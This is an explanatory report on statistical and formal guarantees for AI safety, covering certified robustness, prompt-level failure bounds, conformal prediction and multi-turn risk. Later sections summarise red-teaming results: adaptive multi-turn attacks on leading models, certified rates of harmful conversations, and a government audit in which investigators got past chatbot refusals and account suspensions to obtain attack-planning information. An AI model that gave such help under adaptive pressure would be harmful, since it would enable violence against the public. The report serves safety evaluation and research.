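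Certificates can be false for reasons other than rounding. A common method for calculating a layer's limit approaches the right value from below, so a program that stops early underestimates L. The radius is the margin divided by L × √2, so if L is 1.25 but the program calculates 1, every radius is 25% too large.

The errors show that the program didn't do what the theorem about globally robust networks assumes, not that the theorem is false. Engineers can verify the certifier itself, as Tobler and colleagues did, and use a method that approaches the limit from above. Brau and colleagues add that some newer models use low-precision arithmetic in training, so the validity of L depends on the whole process, not just the certifier.

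Such errors are more dangerous than the 1,000 false certificates in a million that smoothing allows. Those come from unlucky noise samples and occur at random, so the union bound can account for them. A fault in the certifier can affect every input, and an opponent can search for inputs where it produces a false certificate.

### Certified accuracy so far

In the 2019 ImageNet tests, certified accuracy fell quickly as the radius grew, from 49% at a radius of 0.5 to 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. In 2021, Leino and colleagues reached 63% certified accuracy on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, with certificates that had no chance of error. By 2023, according to Mangal and colleagues, the best results for certificates of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had improved by more than half within a few years, and researchers could also certify ImageNet networks this way.

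More recent work has extended Lipschitz certificates to models with billions of parameters, according to an October 2026 review by Brau and colleagues. Training on synthetic images has added up to 8 percentage points to certified accuracy, and one study of CIFAR-10 found that doubling the training data adds about 5 points. Without certificates, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 against known attacks is 74%. The same research estimates that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly a billion times as many as the 74% model needed.

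These results are for image classifiers. Most language models are transformers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of the best image networks. The obstacle is attention, which a transformer uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Attention multiplies parts of the input by other parts, so there is no limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. Researchers have designed replacements with a limit, but so far these are more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

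Text also needs its own measure of distance. One approach counts the characters or words inserted, deleted or replaced, and certifies that the output stays the same up to a set number of these edits. This works for spam filtering, where a few altered letters don't change whether a message is spam. But adding the word "not" to a question about medicines is a single edit, and it may reverse the right answer.

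### Exact bounds for single prompts

For language models, researchers have therefore worked on a guarantee that doesn't use a radius. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer to one exact prompt breaks a rule. That probability is the failure rate r(c) when the context c is a single prompt.

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these. BEAVER uses them as follows:

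1. Start with the empty answer, which has a probability of 100%.
2. Take the most probable piece of text that is still unresolved. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is a complete answer, let a fixed program judge whether it breaks the rule.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers judged so far. The failure rate is at least the total for the bad answers and at most 100% minus the total for the good ones.
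4. Repeat until every unresolved piece is less probable than a chosen tolerance.

In the paper's toy example, a model has to write a command that lists files, and a few dangerous commands are forbidden. After running the model eight times, BEAVER has found good answers with a total probability of 58% and a bad one with a probability of 9%, so the failure rate for this prompt is between 9% and 42%. BEAVER does not sample, so these bounds have no chance of being wrong. If it had stopped earlier, the bounds would be wider but still valid.

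*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a related method. It searches for harmful answers by following a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to accompany them, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. A poorly chosen direction can make the search less efficient, but the total is still a valid lower bound on the probability of harm. For one prompt, ordinary sampling limited to 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer and gave a 95% interval from 0% to about 5% for that probability. With the same limit, the search proved that it was at least 4 in 10 million.

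The method can show that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe, because it has no upper bound. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models, using their own version of the program. BEAVER identified more prompts as risky in all four comparisons. The largest gap was 47 prompts to 20.

#### From single prompts to a mix of prompts

A bound for one prompt has no radius, meaning it doesn't cover even slightly different prompts. Adding a comma changes the model's probabilities, so the bound has to be recalculated. The model's own reasoning can also change the bound. Wadhwa and colleagues had a reasoning model think through each of ten coding prompts 50 times and bounded the failure rate of its answer after each chain of reasoning. For nine of the ten prompts, the answer was risky after some chains and safe after others.

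They went back to sampling to estimate how models behave on other prompts. For each of three tasks, they combined ordinary requests with instructions designed to make models misbehave, producing a collection of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts. They drew 300 at random from each collection and ran BEAVER on each prompt. A prompt counts as risky if the model has more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule. The number of risky prompts in the sample gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for their share of the whole collection. The table shows the lower ends of these intervals for five open-weight models.

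| Model | Leaking email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

At least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for every model. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the results support it only for privacy. The minimum is 27% for insecure code and just under 14% for toxic text. These minimums need no correction for the number of models, for the same reason that the largest of the pharmacy chain's bounds needed no correction for the number of languages.

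Unlike the exact claim about a single prompt, the claim about the collection is statistical and holds only for that collection. The prompts are deliberately hostile, so the 42% isn't the share of ordinary users who would see a leaked address. It is also only a lower bound on the share of risky prompts, because BEAVER couldn't classify some prompts either way. The upper end of each interval therefore doesn't limit the true share.

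The same method can support a safety claim. If BEAVER found a model safe on all 300 prompts, the rule of three would imply, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of the collection falls outside the safe group. But "safe" here means a failure rate of up to 10%, so the average failure rate across the collection could still be almost 11%. To establish a lower figure, a developer would need a stricter definition of "safe" and more computing for each prompt.

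The amount of computing this takes is the main limit at present. The answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, which is a sentence or two. On the coding task, BEAVER classified 157 of the 300 prompts for Qwen3-4B and left 143 undecided. Making the tolerance ten times smaller reduced the undecided prompts to 99 but took about five times as many runs of the model. The number of possible answers grows so fast with length that BEAVER can't handle a page of medical advice. The bounds also apply only to the model's unmodified probabilities, which outsiders can't see if a company offers its model only as an online service. Like C-SafeGen's bounds, they also depend on how well a program judges the answers.

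### Carrying a certificate to new inputs

Companies that use image classifiers can already cover untested inputs by running a fast, verified certifier on each input during use and sending any that fail to a person. This requires a network with a known Lipschitz bound, a certified radius large enough to matter, and few enough rejected inputs for people to handle. Certificates for changes such as rotation, dirt on the lens or poor light would help most, because these occur every day in a factory, where an attacker who adjusts single pixels may never appear.

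For language models, a larger sample of prompts would make the average more precise, and a sample from real use would make it more relevant, but neither would bound the failure rate for the next prompt. Such a bound would require a limit on how much the failure rate can change from one prompt to another. If someone proved that a single edit changes the failure rate by at most 0.5 percentage points, a bound of 1% for one prompt would guarantee at most 6% for every prompt within ten edits. The limit is only useful if it is small, and it can't be small everywhere, because a model that answers well has to react strongly to some single words.

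## Can a guarantee be given for every context without assumptions?

Nobody has shown that the assumed limit on how fast the failure rate changes from one prompt to the next holds for a language model. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, needs no such limit. It turns the output of any model, even a bad one, into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. But that probability is an average over inputs, and statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee it for every input and still give informative answers.

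### Sets of answers from any model

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) starts with split conformal prediction. Suppose a customer of the pharmacy chain describes a tablet in their own words, and a model estimates the probability that it is each of 200 medicines. The chain wants a shortlist that contains the right medicine 90% of the time.

1. Set aside 999 past descriptions that played no part in training the model, along with the right medicine for each.
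2. Give each description a score that is high when the model did badly. Here the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right medicine.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest. (The new description will make 1,000 in total, and 900 is 90% of that.) Suppose this cut-off is 0.97.
4. For the new description, list every medicine with a score of 0.97 or less, which means every medicine that the model considers at least 3% likely.

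The new customer's right medicine also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. That score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. If it is, the right medicine is on the list. A poor model produces high scores and therefore long lists, but the right medicine still has a 90% chance of being included.

The guarantee depends on one condition, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Independent cases from an unchanging source meet this condition. "Without assumptions" therefore means without assumptions about the model or how answers depend on inputs.

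The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over customers. A 95% guarantee can hold for a method that is always right for 95% of customers and always wrong for one group that makes up the other 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. Patients would prefer conditional coverage, which guarantees 95% for each of them, whatever their age and medical history.

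### One input that nobody has seen

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage in this setting. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, if a method guarantees conditional coverage for its numerical intervals whatever the distribution of the data, those intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, such as a precise value of a continuous measurement.

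Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, published a short proof in August 2026. Applied to the shortlist of medicines, it goes like this:

1. Choose an input x that has no chance of appearing in the held-out data.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one except at x, where chance alone picks the right medicine from all 200.
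3. To keep its promise in the second world, the method's list at x must contain a randomly picked medicine at least 90% of the time. The list must therefore have at least 180 medicines on average.
4. The held-out data follow the same pattern in both worlds, because x never appears in them. The method therefore lists at least 180 medicines on average in the real world too.

The chain could do as well if it ignored the data and listed all 200 medicines nine times out of ten and none otherwise. If the answer is a number with no upper limit, the same argument works for longer and longer ranges, so the expected length is infinite.

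Tibshirani and colleagues derive this from the theory of hypothesis tests by treating a prediction set as the answers that a test fails to reject. Coverage limits how often the test rejects the right answer, while a small prediction set requires it to reject wrong answers often. A theorem from 1955 implies that no test can distinguish between two possibilities that produce the same data. At x, the test can therefore reject a randomly picked answer at most 10% of the time.

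A prompt isn't strictly a continuous input, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, but the argument still works if x is merely unlikely to appear. If a description has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up, the probability that the 999 held-out cases include it is at most 0.1%, and the list must still contain at least 89.9% of the medicines on average. By contrast, a language that accounts for 5% of use appears in the data many times, so the chain can measure coverage there directly.

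The same reasoning applies to failure rates. Suppose a testing method gives an upper bound on the failure rate at every prompt, and each bound is correct with 95% probability, whatever the system. A system that always fails at one untested prompt can match the real one everywhere else, so it can produce the same test results. The method must therefore give a bound of 100% at that prompt at least 95% of the time. Proofs about software avoid this problem because they are based on the code instead of a sample of its behaviour.

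### Every group above a certain size

A weaker guarantee would cover every group of customers that makes up at least a share δ of the total. If α is the permitted error rate in each group, a simple way to meet this guarantee is to hold the overall error rate to α × δ, since no group's error rate can exceed the overall rate divided by the group's share.

With α at 10% and δ at 5%, the overall error rate cannot exceed 0.5%, so the method needs marginal coverage of 99.5% instead of 90%. If prediction errors are normally distributed, this makes the intervals about 71% wider. Split conformal prediction also needs at least 199 held-out cases to give a finite interval at 99.5%, compared with nine at 90%.

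Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better when inputs are continuous. This is because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think to name, such as the customers whose lists are wrong. If 2% of lists were wrong, those customers and enough others to make up 5% would form a group with an error rate of 40%. Finite data can't rule out that such a group exists and can be identified in advance from its members' descriptions.

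### Promises that data can support

The chain can get useful guarantees by specifying its groups before it looks at the data. If the groups don't overlap, as with languages, it can calculate a separate cut-off for each. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a slightly stricter cut-off for each large enough group the customer belongs to, and use the highest.

The number of groups can even be infinite, provided their VC dimension, the measure of complexity used earlier for filters, is small compared with the amount of data. If each group is everyone within some distance of a given person, and d numbers describe each person, the VC dimension is d + 1. With ten measurements per patient and plenty of data, the method gives nearly the best intervals of its type. But if 4,096 numbers represent each text and there are only 2,000 examples, no method that relies on exchangeability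 alone can do meaningfully better than simply raising marginal coverage.

#### A class of deployment mixes

Conditional coverage amounts to marginal coverage under every deployment mix. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès relax it by requiring coverage only under a chosen class of mixes. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, describe the main case, in which each mix reweights the original one by a non-negative combination of a fixed list of features. If the features are a constant and the customer's age, the guarantee covers any shift in which the weight on customers rises or falls linearly with age. It doesn't cover a shift to customers aged 40 to 45 alone, unless the chain adds that group as a feature. If the features are group memberships, the guarantee holds for each group, even if the groups overlap.

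To do this, the method lets the cut-off vary with the features. For each possible answer, it adds the new case with that answer to the held-out data, refits the cut-off, and keeps the answer if its score is no higher than the cut-off for that case.

#### Between the average and the worst case

Lee and Ren propose a scale that runs from the average to the worst case. They take the error rate in each neighbourhood of similar inputs, raise it to the power k, average over neighbourhoods, and take the kth root. The result must be at most α. When k is 1, this requirement limits only the average error rate. As k grows, the requirement approaches a limit on the error rate in every neighbourhood.

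Applying Markov's inequality to the kth power of the error rate gives a tighter bound as k increases. If α is 10%, the share of neighbourhoods with an error rate of 20% or more is at most (0.1/0.2)ᵏ, which is 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3. The guarantee doesn't identify which neighbourhoods these are.

For k = 2, the method draws random neighbourhoods and assigns two held-out cases to each. If two cases from the same neighbourhood are independent, the chance that the method misses the right answer in both is the square of that neighbourhood's error rate. The method weights the pairs so that crowded and sparse neighbourhoods count equally, and chooses the smallest cut-off that keeps the share of double misses, plus a small correction, at or below α².

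The method uses neighbourhoods because a data set usually has only one outcome for each exact input. But testers can run the same prompt on a language model twice. Suppose 10,000 random prompts produce 100 failures on the first run. With 95% confidence, the average failure rate is at most about 1.2%, so prompts that fail at least 10% of the time make up no more than about 12% of use. If testers run every prompt again independently and none fails both times, the average squared failure rate is at most 0.03%, and the 12% limit falls to 3%.

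### Language models on easy and hard questions

Two studies from 2026 show how uneven coverage is for language models and the drawbacks of correcting it. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) generate several answers to each question and have a second model score them. They keep the answers whose scores meet a cut-off, aiming for a set that contains at least one correct answer with a stated probability. They use the approach of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès to vary the cut-off with each question's estimated difficulty, whereas the usual method applies one cut-off to all questions.

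They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and captions for photographs (Flickr8k). The table shows how often the set contained a correct answer in each test, and the last column gives the results for the more cautious of their two main versions. They split the trivia questions into two groups and the other tests into five groups by difficulty.

| Test | Target | Overall, one cut-off | Worst group, one cut-off | Worst group, varying cut-off |
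|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 76.3% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 88.8% |
| Flickr8k | 97% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 95.2% |

With one cut-off, the mathematics test met its 95% target overall, but about a fifth of the sets for the worst group had no correct answer. The varying cut-off closed more than half of that gap without keeping more answers per question. The worst group still fell short of 95%. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers smooth reweightings by difficulty, not each fifth of the questions separately.

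Most of the gain came from varying the cut-off, not from the conformal correction. A learned cut-off without the correction reached 76.3%, 88.5% and 94.5% for the worst groups in the three tests. The correction mattered more on simulated questions, where it raised the worst group's figure from 84.3% to 88.7%. Ye and colleagues also prove a theorem they call conditional coverage, but it conditions on the held-out data, not the prompt, so it still concerns an average over prompts.

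#### How often the model has to abstain

Conformal risk control extends the idea from missed answers to other kinds of error. For example, it can let a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate among its answers below a limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum share of questions on which any such system must abstain. Suppose the model would get a share μ of all questions wrong, the limit is α, and the system answers a share p. At best, it abstains only on questions it would have got wrong. Then μ is at most α × p + (1 − p), so the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions.

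If the model is wrong 20% of the time and the limit is 10%, it must abstain on at least 11% of questions. A separate limit for each group can raise this minimum. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 38%. The model must then abstain on at least 31% of the hard questions, which is 15.6% of all questions. In practice it will abstain on more, because its confidence doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

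Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and error limit, with limits up to 20%. The best of three statistical methods could certify only 80 of them, or 11%. In most tasks, the models' error rates were far above the limit to begin with.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured what is lost by adding group guarantees, using 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They set a 10% limit on errors and sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's confidence. They compared a single threshold with a method that set thresholds for each group and for the whole set, with a union-bound correction. They split the questions at random 500 times, each time using half to set the thresholds and half to test them.

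| Model | Questions answered, one threshold | Questions answered, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% |

To meet the group guarantees, two models abstained on just over half the questions and the third on almost 92%. On a harder test, where Qwen and Gemma were wrong more than 56% of the time without abstention, both abstained on every question.

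With group thresholds, the worst group exceeded the 10% limit in 1% to 2.4% of the splits, compared with 70% to 96% under the standard single threshold, depending on the model and the mix of questions. But when Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until the model answered equally few questions, it protected the groups about as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer questions. The group method's practical advantage is that it finds a safe level of caution by itself, whereas the researchers had to take that level from the group method's results to set the single threshold.

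The single threshold also did badly when the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half. The overall error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama. It did not exceed 10% in any trial for either model when each group had its own threshold.

Even without a change in the mix, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of splits, although its guarantee allowed only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of calibration questions. They also chose the most permissive of 100 thresholds that passed, without correcting for the number they tried, which could have the same effect.

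### Assumptions that would buy more

Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact conditional coverage at every input. The interval assumes that the average answer is a linear function of the inputs, and that the errors are independent and normal with the same spread everywhere. Cases far from an input are then informative about it, because the same line applies to all of them. Analysts can check the errors for curves or changes in spread, which would refute these assumptions. Bengio and colleagues' harm bound instead assumes that the prior gives the true theory some weight.

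Smoothness is a weaker assumption than linearity. If the distribution of answers changes gradually from one input to the next, methods that use nearby cases can approach conditional coverage as the data grow. Experts may know where this assumption is reasonable. For example, the safe dose of a medicine might change gradually with body weight but jump at the age when a child can take the adult tablet. The chain could then treat children and adults as separate groups and assume smoothness only within each.

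Even marginal guarantees depend on the source of the data staying the same, which developers can check by labelling new cases. When Salem and colleagues changed Qwen's prompt so that the model reasoned step by step, the error rate under the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold, set with examples from the new prompt, reduced the rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

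Kotte moved thresholds from one data set to another in 16 trials and found that 14 exceeded the limit. A monitor that received the correct answer to every question, including those the model had skipped, kept all 16 trials within the limit. Kotte also proves that if a system gets feedback only on the questions it answers, no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary changes while still answering any questions. A developer who expects such changes would have to pay people to label some of the skipped questions.

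Smoothness is harder to check than a change of source. The chain could take random pairs of similar questions and test whether their failure rates differ by more than the assumed limit. But even if it could measure those rates exactly and found 3,000 pairs all within the limit, by the rule of three up to about one pair in a thousand could still break it. So the test of the assumption would itself support only a claim about the average pair.

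## When contexts react to the system or are chosen by an opponent

A random sample of questions is a good guide to future questions only if both arise in much the same way. Someone who wants a dangerous answer picks each question deliberately, often after seeing how the system handled the last one. Even without an opponent, a system influences its own contexts, because its output at one step becomes part of its input at the next.

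### Who moves first

We can read the order of quantifiers as the order of moves in a game between a developer, who picks the safeguard, and an opponent, who picks the context. "For every context there is a safeguard that works" means the opponent moves first and the developer responds, while "there is a safeguard that works in every context" means the developer moves first.

In the painkiller example, the failure rate is 0% if the pharmacy chain sees who is asking before it chooses between giving full answers and withholding the figure. If it has to commit to one safeguard first, the opponent can pick the group that this safeguard fails, and the rate is 10%. Choosing after seeing the context never gives the developer a worse result than committing first. For any safeguard s₀ and context c₀, the lowest failure rate of any safeguard in c₀ is at most r(s₀, c₀), which is at most the highest failure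 rate of s₀ in any context.

Before release, a developer can collect a list of attacks and adjust the safeguard until it blocks them all. After release, attackers can adjust their attacks to get past that safeguard. Geller reports in *Leading AI models are more vulnerable to malicious prompts than vendors claim* that in Cisco's tests of 15 leading models, attackers who could adapt over several turns succeeded 8% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 65% for single prompts.

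#### Tossing a coin

In 1928, John von Neumann proved that the order of moves doesn't matter if both players can randomise, each has finitely many options, and one player's loss is the other's gain (the minimax theorem). The chain's best choice is the even coin toss from the first section, which fails 5% of the time in both groups. Any other odds would raise the failure rate in one group. The opponent can force a 5% failure rate by drawing half the questions from each group, because either safeguard then fails 5% of the time. Neither side can improve on 5% by moving second.

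This works only if the opponent chooses the context without knowing the result of the toss. It also assumes that each question gets only one answer. If the chain tosses a new coin for every attempt, a member of the public who keeps asking has a 97% chance of getting a full answer within five tries, which brings the failure rate back up to 9.7%. The chain could instead toss once per customer, as long as customers can't open new accounts.

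The calculation is also valid only if the table lists every context the attacker can use. If the attacker finds a third context in which both safeguards always fail, the guaranteed rate is 100% however the coin lands. And because the 5% is an expected rate, it is more useful for harms that add up than for a harm that must never happen.

### Small risks over a long session

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. If each of 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of failure, the union bound limits the chance of at least one failure in the session to 10%. If the steps are independent, the chance is 9.5%. It can be lower if failures tend to occur in the same sessions. Over 1,000 steps, the union bound reaches 100% and so sets no limit, while the chance for independent steps is 63%.

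To reduce the risk of a 100-step session to 0.1%, the developer would need a bound of 0.001% per step. By the rule of three, that takes about 300,000 single-step tests without a failure. Testing complete sessions instead would take about 3,000 sessions without a failure, which is also 300,000 steps. Testing steps separately therefore doesn't reduce the amount of testing, and it loses information about how one step affects the next. Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow avoids this accumulation of risk, because if the failure rate is zero at every step, it is zero for the whole session.

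*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to reduce how much the guarantee weakens over a conversation. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, then k turns are all safe with probability at least pᵏ. With p at 95%, this lower bound falls to about 8% after 50 turns. The paper instead sorts the states of a conversation into modes, bounds the chance of staying safe within each mode and when moving between modes, and then finds the worst route through them. The resulting lower bound is about twice the simple one, which is a real gain but would still be only about 16% in this example.

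#### Histories that the system wrote

The per-step failure rate measured in testing may be wrong for a long session. Testers usually start each test from an ordinary, correct history, whereas in use an agent continues from whatever it has already done. Suppose an agent with a clean history has a 0.1% chance of failure at each step. At each such step it also has a 1% chance of recording a wrong fact, which is harmless by itself but raises the chance of failure to 1% at every later step. Over 100 steps, about 32% of sessions will end in failure, more than three times the 10% limit calculated by applying the union bound to the 0.1% rate. That limit is too low because the 0.1% rate applies only to clean histories, and many of the later steps don't have one.

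Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how quickly mistakes can accumulate when a program learns by imitating an expert. Suppose the program errs 0.1% of the time while it follows the expert's path, but its first error takes it off that path and it gets every remaining step wrong. Over 100 steps it will average about five mistakes, instead of the 0.1 it would average if it returned to the path after each error. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as long as the first error remains unlikely.

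#### Harm that no single step contains

The union bound also assumes that a session does harm only if some step does. In separate answers, the charity's agent might tell a caller which town a donor lives in, who employs them, and what year they made a large gift. Each answer could be acceptable alone, but together they may identify the donor. In that case, even a failure rate of zero at every step doesn't bound the probability that the session does harm.

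*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this pattern conversational risk accumulation. Most safety filters check each prompt and reply in isolation, so every turn can score below the threshold while the conversation becomes unsafe. The paper proposes a filter that scores the whole conversation so far. A developer could then make a claim about whole conversations, but would also have to measure the filter's errors on whole conversations.

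### Certifying whole conversations

The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, call for adversarial testing but don't specify how many conversation turns the tests should cover.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, bound the probability that at least one reply in a conversation gives away specified harmful information. Their method, C3LLM, works as follows:

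1. Take a harmful request and collect 100 questions that are related to it but less harmful.
2. Define a probability distribution over sequences of these questions. The researchers use four, including one in which the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one.
3. Draw 50 conversations at random, run them on the model, and have GPT-4o judge whether any reply is harmful.
4. Calculate a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of harmful conversations.

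A hundred questions can form up to 10 billion sequences of five, so this covers far more conversations than anyone could run. The researchers tested 28 scenarios about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. The table gives the median interval across scenarios for the distribution that reacts to refusals.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0.0% to 7.1% |
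| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6% to 40.3% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% to 48.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2% to 73.5% | 56.5% to 83.0% |

With 50 conversations, these certificates are much better at showing danger than safety, because even a model with no harmful conversations gets an upper bound of 7.1%. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless conversations for each scenario and distribution. The medians also don't show the worst scenarios, and each interval has its own 5% chance of error.

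Wang and colleagues compared the certified lower bounds with the share of single questions that produced harmful answers. The lower bound was more than five percentage points above that share in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime scenario and distribution for DeepSeek-R1, and in 95 of 160 for Claude Sonnet 4. Part of this gap arises because a conversation with several questions has more chances to produce a harmful answer. If each of five questions had an independent 10% chance of a harmful answer, 41% of conversations would include at least one. The comparison with fixed five-question conversations is fairer, and the lower bound exceeded their measured rate by more than five points in only 22 combinations for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers call both comparisons rough.

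They also found that context could turn a vague answer into a harmful one. A model could use earlier turns to work out what the user wanted. A test that asks only the final question would miss this.

A C3LLM certificate is still a claim about an average, taken over a distribution of conversations instead of a deployment mix. Even the distribution that reacts to refusals follows a fixed rule, which a human opponent does not have to follow. The researchers accept that some harmful conversation exists for any language model, so they measure how common such conversations are.

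### Four covert tests of chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested what a determined person could get from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, each in under 12 hours. In every case, the investigators triggered safeguards, such as refusals or suspended accounts, but got around them. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO says none of it was new, but the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

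ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios and ran one test on each. One successful attempt refutes a claim that a safeguard works in every conversation. It is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because one success in one trial gives a 95% interval for the success rate of 2.5% to 100%. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, so the results may not apply to the current products.

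Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's commentary on the full report, that the investigators began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and succeeded only when they adapted to the replies. Brinsa adds that OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO still obtained information it considered viable, even though a failure rate that low might look reassuring in an evaluation report.

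### How software and answer format change the result

Developers often wrap a model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools or splits its work into several calls. The model's output at one call can shape its input at the next, so a scaffold is another way for a system to create its own contexts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a bare model's safety scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold.

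The study tested the February 2026 versions of Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2. The models answered 800 of the BBQ questions about stereotypes, 817 TruthfulQA questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 requests that test whether a model refuses the right things, and 500 questions that encourage it to agree with the user's opinion. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 responses.

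| Setup | Safe answers, all four tests | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | 83.5% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 84.4% |
| Critic | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 64.2% |

Map-reduce lowered the pooled score by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds stayed within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for calling them equivalent to direct use.

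That equivalence holds only for the pooled score. With the critic, accuracy on BBQ's clear questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on ambiguous ones rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The effects also differed between models. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's overall score by 15.5 points but raised Llama 4's slightly. On the questions designed to elicit agreement with the user, Opus's score fell 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose 18.8, so the average change across models was close to zero.

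#### The missing answer options

Much of the loss under map-reduce may come from how the model split the questions. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, but the parts the model wrote for the separate calls almost never included the answer options. When Gringras added the options back for 200 questions, Opus recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. Adding the options also changed the instructions, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of the options. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss. On a similar set of 200 questions, asking five models to reason at length changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

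A separate experiment gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, for 4,400 responses. It included two sets of factual questions for comparison.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user (share that resisted) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
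| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The question format also changed which model best resisted the user's opinion. GPT-5.2 led on multiple-choice questions, 57.1% to 42.1% for Opus, but Opus led on open-ended ones, 75.0% to 60.0%. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the scoring.

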